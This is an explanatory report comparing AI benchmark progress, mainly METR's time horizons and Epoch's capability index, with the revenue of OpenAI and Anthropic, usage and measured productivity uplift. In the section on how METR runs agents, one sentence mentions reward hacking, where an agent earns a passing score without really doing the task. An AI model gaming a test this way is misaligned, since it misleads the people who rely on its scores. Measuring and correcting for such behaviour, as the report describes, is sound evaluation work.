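# AI progress on benchmarks compared with AI revenue, usage and measured productivity gains

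## How a benchmark trend can be compared with an economic one

Researchers track AI progress mainly with benchmarks and economic measures. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks on which they compare each new model with the last. The economic measures are what customers pay for AI, how much they use it, and whether people who work with it get more done. Benchmark results have improved quickly and steadily for years, while opinions about the economic effects still differ widely. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add roughly 0.9 to 1.6% to GDP over a decade, with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, who thinks AI could bring economic growth of 10 to 20% a year.

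The best-known benchmark rate comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on most of a set of 170 tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps unaided. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. The longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and was near two hours in early 2025. A few months later, another METR team reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that experienced programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR (2025)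 worried that readers would take the slowdown as proof that the tools were useless in general, even though it had just published evidence that they were improving rapidly. The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI more than quadrupled during 2025, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

These results use different economic indicators. Revenue is the money that customers pay to model developers. Companies and journalists usually give it as a run rate, which is recent revenue, most often a month's, scaled up to a full year. Recognised revenue, by contrast, is what a company books in a period under accounting rules. Usage is the amount of work people send to the models, commonly measured in tokens, the units of text, often parts of words, that models read and write and that developers bill for. Adoption is the share of people or firms that use AI at all,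 or with some stated frequency. Uplift is the factor by which AI raises a worker's output or speed.

Trials tend to report changes in task time, which have to be converted into uplift. A tool that cuts the time for a task by 20% gives an uplift of 1/0.8, or 1.25. The 19% increase in task time in the 2025 trial corresponds to an uplift of 1/1.19, or about 0.84. Both figures are speed uplift, which is how much faster given tasks get done. Value uplift is how much more valuable the work as a whole becomes. The two can differ a good deal when people take on other kinds of task once they have AI agents, as some developers told METR (2026) they had done.

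### Doubling times and yearly growth

Benchmark researchers like to quote a doubling time, the time a quantity growing at a steady percentage rate takes to double. Companies and statistical offices quote growth per year. With a doubling time of d months there are 12/d doublings in a year, so

yearly growth factor = 2^(12/d)

Something that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, in a year. To convert the other way, the doubling time in months is 12/log₂(annual growth factor), so a company that triples its revenue every year doubles it about every 7.6 months.

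| Doubling time | Size after a year, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 16 |
| 4 months | 8 |
| 6 months | 4 |
| 7 months | 3.3 |
| 12 months | 2 |
| 24 months | 1.4 |
| 23 years | 1.03 |

The last row is an economy growing at 3% a year.

The doubling time d is in the exponent, so a modest uncertainty about it becomes a large uncertainty about yearly growth. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240 days. That interval corresponds to yearly growth by a factor of 2.9 to 4.6. A revenue series that tripled or quadrupled in a year would fall within this range, so small differences between a benchmark rate and an economic rate deserve little attention. The formula also depends on steady growth. If a quantity doubles in one quarter, the formula gives sixteenfold yearly growth, which is of little use unless the next three quarters are similar.

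### Capability has no natural unit

The conversion works for dollars, tokens and hours, which all have a true zero and a unit of fixed size. It is much less clear that it works for capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, distinguishes three types of scale. An ordinal scale only ranks things. An interval scale, such as Celsius, has equal steps, but 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C. A ratio scale, such as Kelvin, also has a true zero, and doubling is meaningful only on this type of scale. Lewis thinks benchmark scores support a ranking and very little more. For example, someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but it doesn't follow that they are 50% better.

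The research group Epoch AI fits a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), to a model's results on many benchmarks. Epoch AI explains that absolute ECI values are meaningless by themselves. It chose the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150; in an earlier version, GPT-5 scored 2.7. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That is 9% a year from a starting score of 150, but the percentage would differ on the earlier scale, and neither figure describes the models. ECI growth can therefore be stated in points a year, but not as a doubling time.

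Whether the points are at least equal to one another is a matter of dispute. Epoch's position is that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The index rests on an equation for the score of a model on a benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the logistic curve, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With α set to 1, a model that scores 88% has a capability two units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is one unit below it, so they are three units apart. Lewis objects that this gap depends on which curve is used. Other S-shaped curves fit the data about as well and would space the models differently. Lewis concedes that the broad picture would hardly change, and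 the objection seems to weaken comparisons between neighbouring models more than it weakens the overall trend.

Time horizons look safer because minutes have a true zero, but the shape of the trend still depends on the choice of minutes as the unit. Lewis finds that the time horizon of METR's agents doubles with roughly every six additional percentage points of the task suite they solve, so the same results plotted as a share of tasks solved look much more like a straight line than an exponential curve. This may be because the time people need rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them. Treating capability as proportional to time horizon also gives odd results. METR's figures give Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, one of 719, so that single update would count as more progress than all earlier AI development combined.

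Employers pay for labour by the hour, so hours of human work may be the right unit for an economic comparison even if they are the wrong one for intelligence. But time horizon does not convert simply into hours saved. METR (2026), in a note on the method's limits by one of its main authors, points out that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take a person longer to fix. Some tasks are not worth handing over to an agent that succeeds less than 98% of the time. To estimate uplift from time horizon, researchers would have to record how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand.

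METR has also tried to measure AI capability directly in dollars. Its "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which a human becomes better value than an AI agent on the same problem. The first test used a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, where people spend about $2,500 for each one-percent improvement. A dollar figure can at least be compared with revenue without conversion, though a single contest is limited evidence.

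### Why the rates need not match

Revenue and time horizon have grown at similar rates, though similar rates do not necessarily mean that the two measures agree. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculates that a leading developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points so far. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of time horizon, so 15 points would be three doublings, or a factor of eight. Revenue has therefore slightly more than doubled with each doubling of time horizon.

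No theory requires that number, and the benchmarks would be just as accurate if it had been 1.3 or 5. Two equal rates can also have different causes. AI Futures Project lists influences on revenue that are unrelated to better models, including a company's profit margin and the share of its computing power that serves customers. Diffusion, the spread of an existing technology to more users and uses, is another. You and Bye expect that revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while if models stopped improving tomorrow.

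Unequal rates are just as hard to interpret. Adoption cannot exceed 100%, so a share that has gone from 10% to 20% to 40% to 80% cannot double again, however much the models improve. A useless tool gives an uplift of 1, not 0, so a rise from 1.1 to 1.2 is a 9% increase in uplift but a doubling of the gain from AI. AI Futures Project therefore tracks the growth of uplift minus 1. Tracking uplift itself would show a much slower trend in the same data.

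Bottlenecks also hold down the economic figures. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) uses the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory to argue that the part of a process that is hardest to replace limits the speed of the whole. If coding fills 30% of a programmer's week and AI makes it ten times faster, the same week's work takes 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73 of the time, an uplift of 1.37. Doubling the AI's speed again raises the uplift only to 1.40. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) identifies coordination as another bottleneck. It argues that benchmarks mostly test competence at individual tasks and don't measure how well AI systems work with people and with one another inside an organisation.

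Part of the 2025 puzzle may also come from whose working times set METR's scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour task is one a capable newcomer could finish in two hours. On a small set of METR's own coding tasks, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. At that ratio, a maintainer would need roughly 7 to 24 minutes for a newcomer's two-hour task. The programmers in the trial, like those maintainers, knew their code well.

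### Randomized trials and selection effects

Uplift is the only indicator that researchers can measure by experiment. In a randomized controlled trial, they randomly assign the AI tool to people or tasks. Becker and colleagues had developers describe each task in advance, then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed. With enough tasks, the hard ones are split about equally between the two groups, so the tool is the most likely explanation for any difference in average time. Simply comparing people who use AI with people who don't can mislead, because keen users may already have been faster workers.

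A selection effect biases such a comparison when the people or tasks measured differ systematically from those left out. Randomization does not remove this bias if people choose what enters the trial. For example, a programmer might have ten one-hour tasks, where AI would halve the time for five and make no difference to the rest. The true uplift is 10/7.5, or 1.33. If the programmer withholds the five tasks that AI speeds up, because they would be tedious without it, a perfectly randomized trial of the other five will find an uplift of 1. METR's second trial, which began in August 2025, had this problem, and METR expects it to worsen as the tools improve. Measured uplift could therefore lag behind the benchmarks even if actual uplift kept pace.

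Benchmarks have selection effects of their own. METR's note on its method says that test builders mostly pick tasks that models cannot yet do but might manage within a year or two, and that automatic grading favours tasks with a clear right answer. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, on which models matched industry experts while the effects on the economy stayed small. According to AI Engineer's summary of a talk by Joel Becker of METR, he treats field experiments as a complement to benchmarks because they can show what happens in large codebases and in work with other people.

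### Confirmation, delay and contradiction

Levels and growth rates provide little evidence, so it is better to compare changes of pace. If the economic indicators confirm the benchmark rates, their growth should speed up and slow down when benchmark progress does. Two series that both rise will correlate closely even if they are unrelated.

The trends contain few changes of pace to compare, and the clearest is contested. Both ECI and time horizons appear to accelerate in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Lewis suspects that this is partly because benchmark builders turned to maths, coding and multi-step problems at about the same time. You and Bye suggest that coding agents crossed a critical threshold of usefulness around the release of Opus 4.5 in late 2025, after which revenue accelerated, but Lewis sees no matching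 jump in time horizons. A smooth rise in capability can apparently produce a sudden rise in sales, so an economic trend can confirm a benchmark trend without matching its every change of pace.

If economic effects lag behind benchmark progress, economic indicators should follow the same pattern later. This kind of delay is familiar from other technologies. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, told Axios' *2026 is AI's "show me the money" year* (2026) that after a jump in capability there is still a lot of software to build before a task gets automated. A delay is hard to detect while growth is steady. A quantity that doubles every d months and runs k months late follows 2^((t−k)/d), which equals 2^(−k/d) × 2^(t/d). This is the same curve multiplied by a constant, so nobody can tell a late indicator from a smaller one until the pace changes. A halt in benchmark progress would be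 the most informative event, because a delay implies that the economic indicators would keep rising for some time afterwards.

An economic indicator contradicts a benchmark trend if it stays flat while benchmarks rise, for longer than any plausible delay. Without some limit on the delay, no evidence could count against the benchmarks, and the limit has to vary with the indicator. A programmer can switch to a new model on the day of its release, so any speedup in software work should appear within months. Firms have to buy, integrate and reorganise, and You and Bye think diffusion takes a few years. National productivity figures should respond last, because they average over every firm and every kind of work. If a trial still found no speedup among willing programmers after two years and several model generations, that would be serious evidence against treating benchmark gains as a sign of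 economic gains, whereas a flat national statistic over the same two years would be weak evidence either way.

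## The benchmark rates: METR's time horizons and Epoch's capability index

METR calculates a time horizon from how long skilled people take to complete tasks and how often an AI agent succeeds at them. Epoch AI's capability index uses only benchmark scores. Both find that progress has sped up since 2023, but the size of the speed-up depends heavily on which tasks and years they include.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

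METR draws its tasks from two collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and a set of short software problems. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the result. Each task has to be one coherent piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where fixing one bug exposes another.

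METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, METR records two hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

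METR makes each model into an agent by connecting it to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. METR adjusts this set-up on a small separate group of tasks. The agent then makes six independent attempts at every task in the main set, within limits on tokens and time. Reviewers look for reward hacking, where an agent earns a passing score without really doing the task, and change the scores where necessary.

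METR then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. In simplified form the curve is

probability of success = σ(β(log₂ H − log₂ t))

where t is the human time for the task, H is the time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A task of length H makes the bracket zero, and σ(0) is 0.5, so H is the 50% point. Suppose an agent has a time horizon of two hours and β is 0.7. A 30-minute task is two doublings shorter, which gives σ(1.4), or about 80%. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer and gives about 20%. This agent's 80% time horizon is therefore 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% time horizon. With a flatter curve the two are further apart. In February 2026 METR listed Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours for 50% success but only about one hour for 80%.

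A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes about 50% of the time. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour time horizon does not mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. The 50% is an average, and the chance of success can differ widely between tasks of similar length. METR gave GPT-5 a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in each group could get much more out of the model than the 50% figure suggests.

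### The January 2026 revision and the 16-hour limit

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but the recent trend was faster than previously estimated.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth factor, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 |
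| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 |

METR did not rerun the oldest models, so the new figure for the whole period combines old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new ones for later models. The estimated trend since 2023 became faster because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The 95% confidence interval for the 131-day doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which means time horizons grow by a factor of roughly 5 to 11 a year.

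Most revenue and usage data date from 2023 or later, so the 131-day doubling time since 2023 is a more relevant comparison than the long-run figure of seven months. An economic series that grew fourfold a year would be slightly ahead of the long-run benchmark trend but well behind the trend since 2023. The rate from 2024 is faster still, but it covers a short period and few models.

METR corrected its figures again on 3 March 2026 because of a mistake in regularization, a penalty added to a statistical fit to keep it from following noise. Two days later Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, put Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, down from 14.5. Opus 4.5's is now 293 minutes, down from 320 in January. The longer time horizon fell by more, so the mistake had slightly exaggerated recent growth.

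The larger problem is a shortage of long tasks. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours. The two ends are 3.6 doublings apart, or almost sixteen months of progress at the 131-day rate. When an agent succeeds at most tasks of every length, there are few failures from which to locate the 50% point, so the estimate depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

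### How far the doubling time can be trusted

Errors in the human times affect METR's time horizons much more than their doubling time. METR treats each human time as exactly known. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) dropped that assumption and also accounted for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual workers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

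If every human time is too long by the same factor, every time horizon is too long by that factor, and the growth rate does not change. Only an error that varies with task length can distort the growth rate. ErnestScribbler identifies one possible error of this kind, which the available data could not confirm or rule out. If more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, the long tasks would look shorter than they are. Recent models would then have longer time horizons than METR reports, and the true doubling time would be shorter.

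The logistic curve also assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models by replacing that straight-line relationship with a flexible curve. Difficulty for AI barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed almost steadily. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

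Some of the burst in 2024 may be due to models crossing this easy stretch, but that cannot explain all the growth since. In METR's January figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a time horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5, released nine months later, has one of 320 minutes. Both are beyond the easy stretch, and between them the time horizon doubled about every 3.7 months.

The newest measurement shows a similar rate of growth. On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. The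 time horizon is now roughly 40 hours. In January, Cotra had given it only a one-in-five chance of passing about that level by the end of 2026.

The update can measure longer tasks, but most of its human times are estimates, which weakens the original method. A doubling time depends on the ratio between the lengths of long and short tasks. If experts tend to overestimate how long the longest tasks take, growth will look too fast, and so far METR has few completed human attempts of that length to check the estimates against. Continued rapid growth is well supported, but the difference between doubling times of 3.6 months and 131 days (4.3 months) is too small to support strong conclusions.

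### How Epoch combines benchmarks

A single benchmark can distinguish between models only within a limited range of ability. Weaker models all score close to zero and stronger ones close to 100%, so a benchmark usually stops being informative after a few generations of models. To address this, the Epoch Capabilities Index uses item response theory, which test designers developed for exams, to estimate the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. Old models can be compared with newer ones on an easy benchmark, and those newer models can be compared with the latest on a harder one.

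Suppose an old model scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 5% on a hard one, while a new model scores 98% and 50%. The raw gaps of 25 and 45 points look inconsistent, but if both benchmarks have the same steepness, the logistic equation gives a capability gap of about 2.9 units on each. Real results do not agree this neatly, so Epoch AI looks for the values that best fit all the scores.

ECI needs no human timings, so a shortage of people to attempt week-long tasks does not limit it. But it isn't measured in an outside unit such as hours or money, so it cannot show on its own how much work a model could take over.

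### Epoch's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether the faster progress was real or just an impression left by a few striking releases. It used four measures: ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. It took the logarithm of the time horizons, so steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line.

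The researchers fitted eight curves to each metric. The simplest was a straight line, y = a + bt, which means no acceleration. Two others allowed for a break. One let the line change slope at a date estimated from the data, and the other used separate lines for reasoning models and for the rest. The remaining five, which bent upwards by different amounts, were a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola. The hyperbola, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), goes to infinity at the date t₀.

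A more flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves on data not used to fit them. For ECI, Epoch first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its errors on later ones. It then added one observation at a time, refitting the curves and measuring the errors again. The main criterion, chosen in advance, was the average error over the following six months. Epoch also repeated the comparison with different ways of selecting models and checked whether leaving out a few observations changed which curve predicted best.

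There was strong evidence of acceleration in ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index. The separate lines for reasoning and other models gave the best predictions across the three. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual metrics, so Epoch AI does not give a precise growth rate. It also warns that reasoning arrived at about the same time as more computing power per answer and heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. The test cannot separate their effects.

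WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Models get only five attempts per problem to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The benchmark also has only one year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest acceleration could easily go undetected. The result is weak evidence against a general speed-up, but it comes from the metric that differs most from what developers train for.

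Epoch AI cautions that the three accelerating metrics rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields automatically, which makes them good targets for reinforcement learning, and AI companies have deliberately worked on them. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. If so, economic indicators for software should have accelerated after 2024 more clearly than those for most other work. METR also relied partly on a version of ECI to estimate that capabilities at Anthropic now advance about twice as fast as before October 2025, an estimate Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

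### Benchmarks built from paid work

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to test models on ordinary professional work, such as legal briefs, spreadsheets and presentations. Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Other experts in the same occupation compare a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. The usual score is the share of comparisons the model wins or ties.

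Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the first results, at 47.6%. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The gain fell from 23 percentage points to 12, but gains are expected to shrink as scores approach 100%. On a logistic scale like the one behind ECI, the gains are about 1.0 unit in roughly four months and 0.7 units in roughly three, which is much the same pace. Two intervals are too few to establish a trend, but they show no sign that progress on professional tasks was falling behind progress on software tasks.

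The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025, had a very different result. It has 240 projects that paid freelancers had completed, in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The average project took a person almost 30 hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Opus 4.5 later reached 3.75%.

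That was an improvement from six projects to nine, and a doubling time calculated from three extra projects would mostly reflect chance. The low scores are not necessarily evidence of slow progress. On a logistic curve, a one-unit gain in capability raises a score of 40% to about 64%, but raises a score of 2.5% to only about 6.5%. The same improvement in models could therefore raise GDPval scores substantially while hardly changing Remote Labor Index scores, until scores on that harder benchmark reached the steep part of the curve.

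The choice of tasks explains much of the gap between them. GDPval tasks come with the relevant files and a description of the desired product, and usually require one piece of work. The freelance projects are longer and often require several kinds of files that fit together, and one serious fault can make a client reject the whole delivery. Benchmarks of paid work can therefore rise about as fast as software benchmarks when the task is well defined. The 2025 results don't show whether that also holds for whole projects.

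### What the tasks leave out

METR deliberately uses clean tasks so that it can compare people and agents fairly. It gives both everything they need to know at the start. Most real work relies on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with a particular system, which helps to explain why the maintainers of METR's own code were so much faster than its contractors.

METR's tasks are also designed to have clear goals. When METR marked agents' work as a whole, performance fell substantially below the automatic scores, and some code that passed its tests was not good enough to merge into a real project. The November update tried to include more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one task in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered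 none of the designs useful, but Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. Nobody can yet estimate a doubling time from a handful of such tasks.

METR's tasks involve almost no interaction with other people. An agent does not have to find out what a client wants, persuade a colleague or wait for approval. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) noted that agents could not reliably handle even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance, although they beat many experts on tests. Most of an assistant's individual actions are easy, and much of the job's difficulty comes from other people's changing requests.

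These omissions clearly affect the level of a time horizon. Whether they affect its growth matters more for a comparison with the economy, and the best evidence so far comes from AI companies' own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original, easier ones. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They managed 79% of monitoring jobs for training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. The 46% success rate on research tasks suggests a 50% time horizon of two or three hours, compared with about a working week on METR's new suite.

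*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses company data to argue that the benchmark trend itself is misleading. Naam finds that 80%-success time horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio of 33 would amount to a delay of about five doublings, or 22 months at a doubling time of 131 days. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's in-house time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolation implied. A widening gap would mean a slower growth rate as well as a delay.

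Four months is a short period for that conclusion, and the benchmark side of the comparison is an estimate converted from ECI, not a direct measurement. The 80% threshold is also unreliable for messy work. If a quarter of tasks at every length are impossible for an agent because it lacks a password or the request makes no sense, its success rate can never reach 80%, however capable it becomes. Naam discusses impossible tasks, but knowing how much of the gap they explain would require counting them at each company. The 50% figures are less sensitive to such tasks and suggest a considerably smaller gap.

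## The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, 2023 to 2026

Customers decide what to pay for AI by trying it on their own work, so revenue avoids some of the problems of benchmark tasks. But revenue also depends on accounting rules, competition between companies and many other things besides better models. The doubling times below follow from the yearly growth factors that You and Bye give for the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic.

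| Period | Combined run rate | Yearly growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion | 3.1 | 7.4 months |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion to $30 billion | 4.7 | 5.4 months |
| January to August 2026 | $30 billion to $105 billion | 7.5 | 4.1 months |

The last growth factor is a projection to a full year from a 3.5-fold rise over about seven and a half months.

METR's time horizons have doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023. Revenue grew more slowly in 2024 and 2025, then matched that pace in 2026. From the start of 2024 to August 2026 it rose fiftyfold, doubling every 5.6 months on average, slightly slower than the slow end of METR's confidence interval (161 days, or 5.3 months). Growth sped up in both series, but later for revenue.

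### Why the two companies belong together

Anthropic's revenue run rate grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, doubling every 3.8 months. OpenAI's tripled between August 2025 and August 2026, doubling every seven and a half months. Anthropic's figures alone would therefore suggest that revenue was growing faster than the benchmarks, while OpenAI's would suggest that it was growing much more slowly. Some of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking OpenAI, which had started out much larger, and adding the two companies' revenue together removes the effect of customers switching between them.

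OpenAI and Anthropic also seem to make up most of the market for the most capable models. The research group Exponential View estimates that the whole generative AI industry had a revenue run rate of about $175 billion in June 2026, after removing double counting (cited in You and Bye). Every other company that mainly develops models was below $1 billion when last reported.

The most important company missing from the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is Google, which sells models as one business among many. Google's new Neon model is gaining market share, according to data from the model marketplace OpenRouter cited in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). When a customer moves from OpenAI to Google, the combined figure falls even though AI has become no less useful.

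### Run rates, recognised revenue and cloud sales

Anthropic and OpenAI calculate their run rates differently. Anthropic annualizes usage charges from a rolling 28-day window and subscription charges from one month, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It uses internal data that no outsider has verified, and cautions that the result is neither accounting revenue nor a forecast. OpenAI adds income from active subscriptions to a year's usage income projected from recent data, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026).

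Recognised revenue can be much lower than the run rate. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion, but its revenue for the whole year was nearly $4.6 billion, according to Dina (2026), *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*. Both figures can be right, because a company that grows ninefold in a year earns much of its money in the last few months. The two measures have the same doubling time unless the growth rate changes. Recognised revenue then lags, because a quarterly total still includes the weeks before the change.

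The two companies also account for cloud sales differently. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic books the sale gross, recording the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI books certain partner sales net, recording only its own share as revenue. Both methods comply with US accounting rules, and the choice depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

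Gross booking makes Anthropic look larger, but it has little effect on the combined growth rate. If it inflates Anthropic's revenue by a fifth, the August total without it would be about $94 billion instead of $105 billion, and the doubling time since the start of 2025 would be 5.0 months instead of 4.9. The doubling time changes slightly because Anthropic's share of the total rose from about 15% to more than 60%.

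OpenAI's reported run rates have caused more confusion. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) reported a run rate of more than $40 billion in mid-August, roughly double the level at the end of 2025. In late September several news outlets reported nearly $70 billion, but in October OpenAI told investors that its run rate at the end of September was close to $50 billion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, explains that the August figure included money from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models to its cloud customers. OpenAI had stopped receiving that money around April.

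The origin of the $70 billion is less clear. Mills's sources describe it as an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method. Dina also relays another account, that one investor estimated it after OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the run rate had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September. Adding 70% to $40 billion gives $68 billion, so the investor may have applied the right growth rate to the wrong starting figure. If so, the $70 billion is a poor guide to how much gross booking would add to OpenAI's revenue.

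Friar's growth rate also helps check the combined series. A run rate of $50 billion at the end of September implies about $29 billion at the end of June and, with steady growth, about $38 billion in mid-August. You and Bye's total of $105 billion is therefore probably only a few billion dollars too high.

### Anthropic's third quarter

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, provided better data on the company in late October. An amendment on 2 November added third-quarter results. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that revenue for the quarter was $16.956 billion, slightly more than the $16.8 billion figure Anthropic had given investors in mid-October.

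OpenAI does not publish accounts, but the press has reported some of its revenue figures. 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report citing Bloomberg, gives revenue of about $6.7 billion for the second quarter and $10 billion for the third, 2.6 times as much as a year earlier. *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026), another Chinese report, puts second-quarter growth at 18%. The other two OpenAI figures in the table are calculated from these growth rates.

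| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $1.4 billion | $3.8 billion | $5.2 billion |
| First, 2026 | $4.7 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.4 billion |
| Second, 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | $18.3 billion |
| Third, 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $27.0 billion |

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from about 144% to 47%. This lengthened the time its revenue takes to double from 2.3 months to 5.4. The slower rate would still multiply revenue by 4.6 in a year.

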